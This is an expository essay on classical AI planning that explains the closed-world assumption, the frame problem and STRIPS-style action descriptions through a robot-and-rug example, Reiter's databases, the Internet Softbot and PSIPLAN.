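# Closed-world assumptions and the frame problem in agents' task models

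## What is a task model, and what does it leave out?

A task model describes the facts, actions and effects that an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, uses to plan. Before acting, the agent uses the model to predict where each available action would lead and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves its goal. Some of the earliest work of this kind took place in the late 1960s and early 1970s at SRI, a research institute in California. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote a planning program there called STRIPS for a mobile robot that pushed large boxes from room to room. Most planning research kept their way of describing actions for many years, as they recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993).

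Nobody can write down everything about a robot's surroundings, so planning programs rely on conventions about whatever the model does not mention. Under the closed-world assumption, any positive statement that does not follow from the model counts as false. The persistence assumption is that a fact keeps its value unless the model states a change. The frame problem is how to represent and reason about what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. These conventions are convenient and mostly right, but an agent that relies on them can follow a plan that is correct according to its model and still do damage while carrying it out.

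### States, actions and plans

A task model's vocabulary is the set of objects, properties and relations it names. Some facts about these never change while the agent works, such as which rooms adjoin each other. A fact or quantity that can change, such as where a box is, is a *fluent*. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a fluent as a function of the situation. For example, whether it is raining in a given place depends on when one asks. A *state* of the model gives every fluent a value.

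An *action description* states an action's preconditions and effects. *Preconditions* are the conditions that the model requires before the agent can carry out the action, and *effects* are the changes that the action makes to fluents. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) sets out the original design of the SRI planner, in which the effects are a list of facts to add to the description of the world and a list of facts to delete. In the paper's action for pushing an object from x to y, the precondition is that the object and the robot are both at x.

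A *goal* is a condition on states, and a *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. A plan solves the problem if the agent can apply its actions in order, starting from the initial state, and the last state satisfies the goal.

The notation do(a,s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and S0 is the initial situation. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, give the example do(put(A,B), do(put(B,C), S0)). Read from the inside out, it stands for the situation that results from first putting block B on block C, then putting A on B.

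### A robot, a box and a rug

Suppose a robot tows a box around a ring of ten squares, numbered clockwise from 0 to 9. The robot and the box always share a square. They start on square 0, and the goal is to have the box on square 4, which takes four moves clockwise or six counterclockwise.

The task model has names for the positions of the robot and the box, and for nothing else that can change. It has two actions:

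| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| tow-cw | Robot and box are on the same square | Robot and box are one square further clockwise |
| tow-ccw | Robot and box are on the same square | Robot and box are one square further counterclockwise |

In the world, a clean rug covers squares 1, 2 and 3, and the robot's wheels would dirty it.

A planner that looks for the fewest moves returns four clockwise tows. The resulting situation is do(tow-cw, do(tow-cw, do(tow-cw, do(tow-cw, S0)))). Brachman and Levesque use "situation" to mean a history of actions, so six counterclockwise tows lead to a different situation. In the model, both routes end in the same *state*, with the robot and the box on 4, even though one of them ends with a dirty rug in the world.

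### The model's state and the world's

McCarthy and Hayes used "situation" in an older, broader sense, for the complete state of the universe at an instant. They added that nobody would completely describe one. A reasoning program would hold some facts about a situation and deduce others from them. The model's state is that small set of facts, so many different states of the world fit it. For example, "Robot on 4, box on 4" is true whether the rug is clean, dirty or absent.

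The same caution applies to do(a,s). McCarthy and Hayes wrote it as result(p,σ,s), with p for the person acting and σ for the action or strategy, and they warned that it has a definite value only within a representation of the world. In their example, someone asks a man how he would feel tonight if he challenged a third person to a duel tomorrow morning and that person accepted. He might well answer that it depends on how he came to issue the challenge, for example whether the words popped out of his mouth for no reason or a drug made him belligerent. An action that nobody is going to take has a definite outcome only in a model, because the model's author has decided which details the outcome depends on.

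In Nilsson and Fikes's account, the planner applies an *operator*, which changes only a description of the world, and a separate *routine* moves the robot. Fikes and Nilsson report that, with the real robot, the state after an action often differed from the one the planner had expected, because of faults in the world model, in the robot's moving parts, or in both.

In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) use the idea of an *interpretation* to describe what would make a model right about the world. An interpretation maps the model's names to things and properties in the environment. Under this mapping, each state of the model should correspond to a situation that can occur. Whenever the model allows an action, performing the corresponding activity should bring about a situation that corresponds to the predicted state. They concede that in practice there may be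 no mapping that fully meets these demands.

The ring model meets them. Every clockwise tow moves the robot and the box one square clockwise, so the model's predictions about their positions are always correct. But an interpretation links the names in the model to the world, and the model has no name for the rug. A model can therefore be accurate about everything in its vocabulary and still leave out something that the robot's actions change.

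### Four things a model can omit

Leaving the rug out of the vocabulary is only one way to overlook it. A modeller who does have words for rugs can still fail to list where one lies, or what the wheels do to it, or when the robot is able to roll onto it. A planner treats these gaps differently:

| What is missing | Example on the ring | What the planner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, from the initial state | The vocabulary has a property "rug on square x", but nobody listed squares 1, 2 and 3 | The fact is false: there is no rug on those squares |
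| An effect, from an action description | The initial state lists the rug as clean, but the tow actions have no effect on cleanness | The fluent is unchanged: the rug is still clean after the robot has crossed it |
| A precondition, from an action description | The robot can roll onto the rug only if it lies flat, but the tow actions do not require this | The condition is not needed: the tow works on a rumpled rug too |
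| A thing or property, from the vocabulary | The model has no word for the rug or for cleanness | Nothing at all |

Whether an unlisted fact counts as false depends on the model's format. In STRIPS-style planning languages, a state is a list of the facts that are true, so any fact left out is treated as false. *Automated Planning and Acting* uses a format in which a state assigns a value to every fluent. If a modeller forgets to give a fluent a value, the state is incomplete, and a program can catch the mistake.

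No such check exists for a missing effect, because modellers are supposed to omit any fluent the action doesn't change. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), has an example similar to the ring, in which a delivery robot moves clockwise or counterclockwise among a coffee shop, an office, a mail room and a laboratory. One of its rules is that a robot with coffee still has coffee after any action except delivering it. As the textbook points out, this means the robot can never drop, drink or lose the coffee, and nobody can steal it. The modeller didn't write down any of these claims; they follow from listing delivery as the only way the robot can stop having coffee.

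The same robot's action of moving clockwise has an empty set of preconditions. In logic this amounts to the condition "true", so the planner may use the action in any state. That may be accurate for a toy robot, but for a real one it leaves out the possibility that a flat battery or a locked door will prevent the move.

Unlike the other three, a gap in the vocabulary leads to no false belief. The planner for the ring has no terms for describing the rug, so it cannot conclude that the rug stays clean. Nobody can state a goal about the rug either, because goals are written in the same vocabulary. Poole and Mackworth distinguish an achievement goal, which must hold at the end, from a maintenance goal, which must hold in every state the agent passes through and often serves safety. "Keep the rug clean" would be a natural maintenance goal here, but the ring model cannot express it.

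Adding the missing word is not enough to fix this. Suppose the modeller notices the rug, adds a fluent for its cleanness, lists it as clean at the start, and leaves the two tow actions unchanged. The planner, which previously drew no conclusion about the rug, now wrongly concludes that it is still clean after four clockwise moves. If the modeller also adds the maintenance goal, the planner returns the same four-move plan, now with a proof that the plan keeps the rug clean. However, a camera image of a dirty rug would now contradict a prediction, which gives the robot or its owner a chance to discover that an effect is missing.

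### Why every model omits something

The plainest reason to leave details out of a task model is size. Each yes-or-no fluent doubles the number of combinations a model can express, so thirty of them multiply it by more than a billion. A textbook example in *Automated Planning and Acting* has two robots, three loading docks, three containers and three piles to stack them in. Its fluents allow 1,019,215,872 combinations of values, but fewer than 750 describe an arrangement that could occur. The model already leaves out the roads, the robots' wheels and the colours of things. Planners avoid listing states one by one, but a larger vocabulary still means more work for whoever writes the model and usually more for the program that searches it. The 2020 workshop paper *On-line Learning of Planning Domains from Sensor Data in PAL* gives both as reasons to keep only the details that bear on the agent's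 goals. It also recognises that a model can leave out too much, as when a robot's map of a building lacks details the robot needs.

Even with faster computers, a task model would have to leave things out, because much of the information is unavailable. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of a gas. In theory, its state consists of the position, velocity and excitation of every particle, but nobody measures these for even one molecule, so people describe the gas by its pressure and temperature. McCarthy and Hayes call a representation *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form, and *epistemologically adequate* if someone can use it to express the facts they actually have. A description of the world as particles and forces may be metaphysically adequate, but nobody could use it to record that John is at home.

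What belongs in a model also depends on the task. The angle of a robot's gripper matters a lot for opening a door but hardly at all for deciding which room to fetch a parcel from, so a robot may well use two models that include different details. Nau's lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025) show a five-step plan for carrying an object between rooms that leaves out how to open the door, navigate and grasp the object.

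### Why omission is usually harmless

Most of what a model leaves out would not change the decision. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Mr. Smith who is offered $250 for his car. His picture of the sale does not specify what his state of mind would be if he sold at that price or how quickly he would get back to his office, but it is still good enough for him to turn the offer down.

Fikes and Nilsson reached a similar view from running a robot. They write that the actual state rarely matches the predicted one exactly, and doesn't need to, because most aspects of a situation don't affect whether the plan succeeds. Their program therefore computed a "kernel" for each step of a plan, the facts that must hold at that point for the remaining steps to work. To find these facts, it traced the goal and the preconditions of later actions backwards through the plan. On the ring, after two of the four clockwise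 moves, the kernel is that the robot and the box are both on square 2. The plan will still work if anything else differs from the prediction.

Other parts of the machine also make up for some of the model's omissions. Poole and Mackworth assume a lower-level controller that can carry out each action, and Nau's five-step plan likewise leaves grasping and door-opening to more detailed procedures. Planning researchers disagree somewhat about how much a model can omit. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) argued that models made of preconditions and effects are often too abstract to be much use to an agent that has to act, and that the field had worked harder on searching such models quickly than on making them predict well. Nau takes a more relaxed view in his slides, where he says that most real environments break the assumptions of simple planning, but that the resulting errors are acceptable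 if they are infrequent and don't have severe consequences.

The rug passes Fikes and Nilsson's test because no step of the four-move plan depends on the rug being clean, and the box reaches square 4 either way. But a kernel contains only what the plan needs to succeed, so checking it gives no warning about something people value for other reasons.

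## When is a fact missing from the model taken to be false?

A STRIPS-style planner makes the closed-world assumption, so it treats a rug as absent if its model doesn't list one. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, defined this assumption exactly while working on databases that answer questions by logical deduction. With ordinary logic, these databases could not answer some very easy questions.

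### One question, two answers

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) uses the example of a school database with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The question is who does not teach B.

Anyone reading the list would say c and d. Under the *open-world assumption*, the database returns no names. A teacher counts as an answer only if the database proves that the teacher doesn't teach B, and the four facts don't prove this for c or d. To get the expected answer, someone would have to add eight negative facts by hand, because four teachers and three students make twelve pairs and only four are on the list.

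The *closed-world assumption* supplies those eight facts automatically. Let DB be the database, and let P(t) stand for any positive fact about named objects, such as Teach(c,B). The assumption adds the set

N = {¬P(t) : DB does not prove P(t)}

where ¬ means "not". An object then answers a question if DB and N together prove that it does, whereas in an open world DB has to prove it alone. N contains ¬Teach(c,B) and ¬Teach(d,B), so the answer is c and d.

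Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that isn't listed in the model is taken to be false if it can't be proved from the facts and rules that are. In Reiter's inventory example, the database lists Acme as a supplier of part p1 only. But by the rule that whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts, it follows that Acme supplies p3, so the closed-world assumption doesn't deny this.

Nobody has to write N down either. Reiter proved that if DB and N don't contradict each other, a program can answer a simple negative question, such as which teachers don't teach B, by removing the teachers who provably teach B from the list of all teachers.

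The robot and the box can each be on any of the ring's ten squares, which makes 20 possible position facts. The modeller lists only the two that are true at the start, "robot on 0" and "box on 0", and the other 18 are false by default. In an open world, the modeller could get the same 18 by adding a rule that nothing is on two squares at once. But that works only because positions exclude each other, and the modeller couldn't use such a rule to establish which squares lack a rug.

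Reiter argued in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) that "most of what we know about any world is negative." An airline timetable, for example, lists only the direct flights that exist. It has no entry for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Moscow or from Toronto to Bombay, so a traveller rightly concludes that neither exists.

The timetable works because the airline knows all its own flights. Reiter said explicitly that the convention assumes total knowledge of whatever the database describes. If the school's clerk isn't sure whether a teaches C, the database can't record the doubt, and leaving the fact out amounts to denying it.

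AI programming languages already used the idea. In PROLOG and MICROPLANNER, "not P" succeeds when the program tries to prove P and fails, a rule called *negation as failure*. The rule works only if the attempt ends. Reiter pointed out that for some theories, such as arithmetic, no algorithm can establish in general that a statement has no proof. A database with finitely many names and no functions for building new ones avoids this difficulty, and so does the ring.

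Leaving out negative facts also removes a check on mistakes. Reiter describes a scene in which cube C2 supports cube C3. If someone then enters that C3 supports C2, the entry conflicts with no positive fact on the list, only with the negative rule that two blocks can't support each other. He concluded that a database can answer questions without negative knowledge but still needs it to catch bad updates. On the ring, a programming error that records the robot's new square without deleting the old one would leave the robot on two squares at once, and the closed-world assumption would not expose the error.

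### When the assumption contradicts the database

The closed-world assumption fails on statements containing "or". Suppose a blurred camera image shows the box on square 4 or square 5, so the modeller enters "box on 4 or box on 5". The database proves neither "box on 4" nor "box on 5", so the assumption adds the negation of each. The three statements can't all be true. Reiter gives the same example in abstract form, where "Pa or Pb" implies neither Pa nor Pb, so the assumption adds both negations. In classical logic a contradiction proves everything, including that the box has already reached its goal.

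Reiter proved that a large class of databases never has this problem, because a consistent database made only of Horn clauses stays consistent when the closed-world assumption is added. A *clause* is a list of facts and negated facts joined by "or", and a *Horn clause* has at most one fact that isn't negated. "If x supplies y and z is part of y, then x supplies z" is a Horn clause, because it means "x doesn't supply y, or z isn't part of y, or x supplies z". "Box on 4 or box on 5" isn't a Horn clause, because neither of its two facts is negated.

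A Horn rule has at most one conclusion, so it never requires one of two facts to be true without specifying which. A program can therefore start from the listed facts, apply the rules until they produce nothing new, and treat everything else as false, and every rule will still hold.

A Horn database stays consistent when missing facts are taken to be false, but some non-Horn databases do too. If a database contains "box on 4 or box on 5" and the modeller adds "box on 4" once the camera clears, the database is still not Horn. The only fact now assumed false is "box on 5", which causes no contradiction. Reiter said he knew of no exact description of the databases that stay consistent.

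The initial state of a STRIPS-style planner lists only positive facts, so it is always Horn and this contradiction never arises. But such a list can't express the ambiguity of the blurred image. The modeller has to write "box on 4", write "box on 5", or leave the box out, and the planner will treat whichever they choose as settled. A richer logic would at least have produced a contradiction that somebody might have noticed.

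### Unlisted objects and double names

The answer "c and d" also depends on two other assumptions. The *domain closure assumption* is that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. The *unique names assumption* is that different names stand for different individuals. Reiter (1981) stated both alongside the closed-world assumption in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. He considered the closed-world assumption by far the hardest of the three to express in logic, and thought that circumscription, John McCarthy's method of giving a property as few instances as possible, had captured it.

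"c and d" is an incomplete answer to the question of who doesn't teach B if the school has a fifth teacher who doesn't teach B and isn't in the database. The answer is wrong if c is another name for b, who does teach B. This could happen if a teacher married and the office opened a second file under the new name.

Domain closure makes an agent overlook objects that its model doesn't name. Suppose the goal is to bring every box to square 4. Many planners handle "every" by writing out one goal for each named box. If the model names only one box and a second is on square 7, the agent moves the first and treats the goal as met. Similarly, a condition such as "nobody is in the corridor" comes out true whenever the model's list of people is empty, even if someone is there.

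Under the unique names assumption, different names are taken to refer to different things, even when they refer to the same thing. A program told to overwrite "old-draft" and leave "thesis" alone will treat these as separate files. On a Unix computer, both names can refer to the same file, in which case a plan that is correct according to the model overwrites the thesis.

### What classical planners do with an unobserved fact

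Many planners take problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) is an early manual for the language. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a PDDL problem consists of a domain definition, which contains the actions, and a problem definition, which contains the particular case. The initial state goes in the problem definition's :init section. For the ring, it could have just two entries, (at robot s0) and (at box s0).

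Any fact not listed in :init is false. The lecture slides in Linköping University's *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2018) treat unlisted facts this way and describe the initial state as complete "relative to the model". Allowing negative facts in :init wouldn't change much. When users of Fast Downward, an open-source planner, discussed the idea on its issue tracker in 2013, one pointed out that it would add some sanity checks, but that any fact left out would still be false by default.

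A model that treats every missing fact as false cannot record that nobody has looked. How the planner treats an unobserved fact therefore depends on how the modeller worded the property. Suppose the robot's camera has never seen square 2, so the model lists nothing about it. If the property is "rug on x" and towing requires that the next square have no rug, the planner assumes there is no rug and sends the robot across. If the property is "x is clear" and towing requires the next square to be clear, the planner assumes the square is not clear and does not send the robot there.

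Because a missing fact is taken to be false, a modeller can make a planner cautious by wording properties so that a missing entry blocks the action. This is useful, but someone then has to confirm that each square marked clear really is clear, and the method only covers hazards the modeller thought of. It also doesn't lead the robot to inspect unmarked squares, because an action that only gathers information can't achieve anything for a planner that counts every fact as true or false.

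### Closing the world in one place at a time

The Internet Softbot (short for "software robot"), built at the University of Washington in the early 1990s, carried out users' requests by running Unix commands and using internet services. Etzioni and Weld (1994) discuss the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*. Suppose the softbot has a record of only one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the closed-world assumption, it concludes that he is the only Mitchell there and sends him the memos. That conclusion is unreliable, because the softbot has records of very few of the people on the internet. But under a plain open-world assumption, it could never conclude that it had found all the Mitchells, no matter how many it had on record.

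A softbot can run the command `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which returns every Mitchell at the university. It then records the names and the fact that the list is complete. This lets it conclude that there are no other Mitchells at Carnegie Mellon, without assuming anything about Mitchells elsewhere. Golden, Weld and Etzioni call the approach a "middle position" in the abstract of *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (1994).

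*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the two stores of information in the softbot's planner, XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information"). The first holds individual facts, each marked true or false. The second holds *local closed-world* statements, written LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern such as "file f is in directory /tex". LCW(Φ) means that every true instance of the pattern is in the first store.

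For example, the Unix command ls -a lists all the files in a directory. Suppose it returns paper.tex and proofs.tex for /tex. XII stores these two facts and adds LCW(parent.dir(f,/tex)). If the planner later checks whether a file called foo is in /tex, it finds nothing in the first store, then finds the LCW statement in the second, so the answer is "false". Without that statement, the answer would be "unknown". A single LCW statement replaces an unlimited number of negative facts, one for every file name that isn't in the directory.

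XII has to keep the second store up to date, because actions change what the softbot has complete information about:

| What the softbot does | What happens to its complete information |
|---|---|
| Runs ls -a in /tex | Gains a complete list of the files there |
| Counts the words in paper.tex | Gains complete information on that file's word count, since a file has only one |
| Deletes every file in /tex | Gains complete information on the contents, even if it never had a list |
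| Compresses a file in /tex | Loses complete information on file lengths, because the compressed file's new length is unknown |
| Moves a new file into /tex | May lose complete information on file lengths, because the new file's length may be unknown |
| Moves a file out of /tex | Loses nothing |

XII also checks for such losses during planning. Suppose one step finds the lengths of all the files in a directory and a later step relies on them. If the plan would move a new file into the directory between those steps, XII can reorder the steps or add one that finds the new file's length.

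These statements solve two problems for an agent with incomplete information. The first is how to achieve a goal that applies to every member of a set. To print every file in /papers, XII first plans and runs ls -a, which guarantees that it has missed none, then writes one printing goal per file. Sometimes it doesn't need the list, because a command such as chmod g+r * gives a user group permission to read all the files in a directory. The second problem is needless searching. Suppose a softbot asks Alaska Airlines for a flight under $80 from Seattle to San Francisco and finds none. If it can't tell that the airline's list of its own flights was complete, it will go on to call every travel agent in the directory, some of them more than once.

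Golden and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the softbot two sets of file-search and file-moving tasks, with and without LCW statements:

| Tasks | LCW | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 of them solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

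The gain was much larger on the set with impossible tasks. With complete information about a directory, the softbot could quickly establish that no file matched and stop. Without it, the softbot kept running commands to find one. In a typical file search it ran ls 16 times more than it needed to. The table understates the difference because the experimenters stopped any problem after 100 seconds, and without LCW the softbot failed to finish eight problems in the first set and one in the second.

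A later paper, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni et al., 1997), reports a hundredfold reduction in the number of actions that the softbot executed. Looking up whether a fact was false took about 2 milliseconds on average, and updating the store took about 1.2. The method is *sound*, meaning that it draws only conclusions that follow from its premises, but *incomplete*, meaning that it misses some that do follow. In the paper's experiments, it made over 99% of the desired inferences. However, all these figures come from one kind of environment, which suits the method unusually well because a program can get a complete list of a Unix directory's contents on request, unlike the contents of a room.

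Even on a computer, the guarantee holds only under Golden and colleagues' assumptions that the softbot's information is correct and that nothing changes without its knowledge. If another user saves foo in /tex just after the softbot runs ls -a, the softbot will wrongly conclude that the file doesn't exist and skip the command that would have revealed it. The softbot relaxed the assumption that nothing changes by giving its information expiry dates.

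### Listing the exceptions instead

An LCW statement is all or nothing, so a single unknown can invalidate it. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) gives the example of a robot that has complete information about the fragile things in box B. The robot then moves a cup into the box without knowing whether the cup is fragile. Its information about fragile things in B is no longer complete, so it must discard the LCW statement. It also loses every conclusion that depended on that statement, including that various other objects in the box aren't fragile, even though moving the cup didn't affect them.

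Babaian and Schmolze start from the opposite end. Their system, PSIPLAN, treats every fact as unknown unless something says otherwise, and its negative statements can cover any number of objects while naming exceptions. One of them reads, in words, "no box contains anything fragile, except possibly the box FragileStuff". They call such a statement a *ψ-form* (psi-form) and write it as

[¬Box(c) ∨ ¬In(g,c) ∨ ¬Fragile(g) except {{c = FragileStuff}}]

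where ∨ means "or". For any container c and any item g, either c isn't a box, or g isn't in it, or g isn't fragile. The exception withholds the claim for FragileStuff without saying that anything fragile is in there.

Someone brings in a new box, Box10, and nobody has looked inside. PSIPLAN adds "c = Box10" to the exceptions and keeps everything else. Suppose the robot can lift a box only if nothing in it is fragile. The ψ-form shows that Box5 is safe to lift, without needing a list of what Box5 contains or of all the fragile objects in the world. There is no such proof for Box10, so the robot can't lift it until it finds out more.

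Babaian and Schmolze drop domain closure as well as the closed-world assumption, allowing for infinitely many objects, most of which the agent will never encounter. They prove that their procedure for updating the agent's knowledge after an action keeps everything it should, and that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the description. An earlier paper of theirs, *PSIPLAN* (2000), gives an example that LCW statements can't express in a world with unlimited objects: a.ps is the only PostScript file in /tex, except possibly fig.

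PSIPLAN does not support conditional effects, which an action has in some states but not in others, although several rival planners do. It also restricts the form of negative statements and cannot express a few LCW statements. It still looks like the better choice for an agent that keeps meeting new objects, because one unexamined cup makes the agent lose only its knowledge about that cup.

Database researchers had been working on similar ideas. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* mentions five formal versions of a local closed-world assumption, the oldest from 1989. One of the five comes from Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas's *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, which has an inference method that covers the Washington group's and misses no conclusions. Researchers still needed a source for the closed-world statements more than a better logic,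 because some action or person has to establish that the information about a given place is complete.

### Completeness statements about actions

XII can handle incomplete knowledge of the state, such as which files exist, but it requires the modeller to specify every effect of every action. If the description of the compress command omitted the change in a file's length, XII would keep treating its old information about file lengths as correct and complete.

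Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, extended the idea of local completeness to actions. They assume that the planner's action descriptions may lack some of the real actions' preconditions and effects. An expert can add statements such as DoesNotMakeFalse(a,x), meaning that action a never makes fact x false. Where the expert has said nothing, the planner counts a *risk*, such as an action that might make false a fact the plan relies on, or an action with a possibly incomplete list of preconditions. The planner prefers plans with fewer risks.

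To test this, they generated plans with incomplete descriptions and simulated them with complete ones. In an experiment on the choice of actions, with 341,469 plans, 74.7% of all plans succeeded, compared with 85.4% of the tenth with the fewest risks. In another on the order of actions, with 195,254 plans, the figures were 76.7% and 87.6%. The planner had no expert statements in either experiment, so the improvement came only from counting risks.

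But counting treats every unstated effect as equally likely. Suppose the ring model also has a fluent for the rug's cleanness and a goal that the rug be clean at the end, but the two tow actions are unchanged. The model then leaves open whether each tow dirties the rug. If each step counts as one risk, the clockwise route across the rug has four risks and the counterclockwise route around it has six, so the planner chooses the route across the rug. An expert could reverse that choice by stating that the counterclockwise tows from square 0 to square 4 never dirty the rug, but the expert would need to have already thought about rugs and wheels.

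The expert would also need a term for the missing fact. LCW statements, ψ-forms and Garland and Lesh's risks are all built from properties and relations that the modeller has named. PSIPLAN can allow for a box that nobody has seen, but it can only consider whether the box might have the listed properties, such as being fragile or containing things. After running ls -a, the softbot can correctly record that it has a complete list of the files in /tex and still have no term for "confidential".

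## Why is it hard to say what an action leaves unchanged?

Under the closed-world assumption, a planner can treat every fact about the starting state as either true or false. It also has to work out what is true after each action, and in ordinary logic a list of the action's effects isn't enough to determine this. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem when they tried to prove that one person could telephone another.

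### A proof about a telephone call

In their example, a person p looks up q's number in the telephone book and then dials it. Two premises are rules about these actions. If p has the book and it lists q, then p knows q's number after looking it up. If p has a telephone and q is at home, then dialling q's number puts them in conversation. The other premises describe the starting situation, S0: p has the book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home.

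These premises don't prove that the call will go through. The dialling rule applies only if p has a telephone and q is at home when p dials. By then p has looked up the number, so the situation is the one that results from the look-up, not S0. The premises about the telephone and q's whereabouts cover only S0, and no rule of logic extends them to the new situation. They don't rule out, for example, that the telephone vanishes when p opens the book.

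McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by strengthening the rule about looking up numbers. The stronger rule adds that if q is at some place and p has some object before the look-up, then q is still there and p still has the object afterwards. They called these additions "quite ad hoc".

The addition about q is also a stronger claim than it looks. Reading a telephone book doesn't move anyone, but q could still go out while p is turning the pages. The new rule excludes this too, so it covers changes that other people make as well as changes that p makes. (Whether dialling would work even then, for example if the telephone system were out of order, belongs to the qualification problem.)

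A *frame axiom* states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes needed only a couple of these for one look-up, but they saw that longer plans would need many more. A task model with n actions and m fluents might need as many as mn.

### Counting frame axioms on the ring

On the ring, a tow can go clockwise or counterclockwise from each of ten squares, which makes 20 moves. There are also 20 position facts, such as "robot on 3", so there are 400 pairs of a move and a fact.

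A clockwise tow from square 0 changes four of the facts. "Robot on 0" and "box on 0" become false, and "robot on 1" and "box on 1" become true. The other 16 facts stay the same. Each of the 20 moves changes four facts and leaves 16 unchanged, so a full description needs 20 × 16 = 320 frame axioms, compared with 80 statements about changes.

All 320 are about things that stay false. The robot and the box share a square, so each tow changes the only two position facts that were true. A typical frame axiom is that if the box isn't on square 7, it still isn't on 7 after a clockwise tow from 0:

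¬On(box,7,s) → ¬On(box,7,do(tow-cw from 0,s))

The number of frame axioms grows with each fluent or action the modeller adds. Adding a fluent for whether a lamp is on requires 20 more axioms, one per move, even though the robot never touches the lamp. Adding a bell-ringing action then requires another 21, one for each fact the action leaves unchanged.

The number of axioms a modeller has to write depends on the notation. With variables for the squares, four axioms replace the 320, one for each combination of a tow direction and a thing on the ring. For example, if the box isn't on square z, a clockwise tow leaves it off z unless z is the next square. The modeller could also record each position as one fluent with ten possible values. Every tow then changes both fluents, so the ring needs no frame axioms until someone adds the lamp.

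### Writing the axioms and reasoning with them

Variables make frame axioms quicker to write, but a program still has to apply them one fact at a time. Working out the whole state after four clockwise tows takes 64 applications, 16 per tow.

This was a practical problem for a planner that SRI used with its robot before STRIPS. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, explained how a theorem-proving program called QA3 could make plans. The user writes axioms for the starting state and for the effects of each action, then asks QA3 to prove that there is a state in which the goal is true. The proof has to construct such a state, and the plan is part of its name. In one example, an object starts at b, and the robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. Asked for a state in which the object is at d, QA3 answers

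push(object,c,d,push(object,b,c,s1))

where s1 is the starting state. Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object to c and then to d.

In this design, QA3 can use a fact about a state only if it can prove that fact for that state. In Green's example, a robot at b asks a local guide for a path to c. The axiom for asking has to include both the path the robot gets and the fact that the robot is still at b. For pushing, he wrote a frame axiom that every object except the pushed one stays where it was. This one axiom covers any number of objects, so it took little effort to write. But QA3 had to use it again after every push, for every object whose position mattered. Green warned that the program would take a long time to solve a problem that depended on many such conditions.

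Green's versions of the Tower of Hanoi show the extra work on a small scale. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and can never put a disc on a smaller one. In one version, the axiom for a move has separate conclusions for the peg that loses a disc, the peg that gains it, and the peg that the move doesn't touch. A single move took QA3 nine resolution steps and two other steps. Green also tried a version in which a single fact describes all three stacks. The untouched stack is then copied along with the other two, and QA3 easily found the seven moves for three discs. That works for three stacks, but a robot's model could contain hundreds of facts about rooms, doors and boxes.

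Bertram Raphael, who also worked on the robot, thought this was a major disadvantage of Green's approach. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (1970), he wrote that after every change of state, the program had to re-establish every unchanged property of the world, including the irrelevant ones.

### The STRIPS convention

Nilsson and Fikes kept QA3 but used it only to answer questions about one state at a time, such as whether an action's precondition is true. A separate procedure, outside the logic, computes the next state. They objected that Green's planner combined the search for a plan with the search for proofs about each state, which made both inefficient. They considered its need for frame axioms "even more serious". Their alternative was to name only the relations an operator affects and "assume that the unnamed relations remain valid in the new world model."

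McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested something similar, borrowed from programming. In ALGOL, the statement location(p) := y gives one variable a new value, and the programmer doesn't have to add that every other variable keeps its old one. They proposed attaching fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes. They also noticed a complication, that fluents may change independently in some circumstances and depend on each other in others, but they didn't develop the proposal further.

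In STRIPS, the operator push(u,x,y) stands for pushing an object u from place x to place y:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Precondition | u is at x, and the robot is at x |
| Delete list | u is at x; the robot is at x |
| Add list | u is at y; the robot is at y |

To apply the operator, STRIPS first checks that the precondition follows from the current model. It then removes the facts on the delete list, puts in those on the add list, and keeps the rest. If M is the set of facts before the action, the set afterwards is

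M′ = (M − deletions) ∪ additions

In *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, Abdulaziz and Lammich apply an action's delete list before its add list because planning researchers seem to agree that a fact on both lists should end up true.

Nilsson and Fikes work through a problem with two objects. Object B is at place b, object C is at c, and the robot is at a. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS finds a plan with three steps:

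| Step | Deleted | Added | Kept by the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from a to c | Robot at a | Robot at c | B at b, C at c |
| Push C from c to b | Robot at c, C at c | Robot at b, C at b | B at b |
| Push B from b to k | Robot at b, B at b | Robot at k, B at k | C at b |

At first, the planner does not choose where to push C. It later chooses b because the robot has to be at b for the last step.

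The plan depends on all four entries in the right-hand column. For example, the robot can push B in the last step only if B has stayed at b during the first two. Green's planner would need two frame axioms for this problem, one for going and one for pushing, and would have to apply them four times, whereas STRIPS needs neither axiom.

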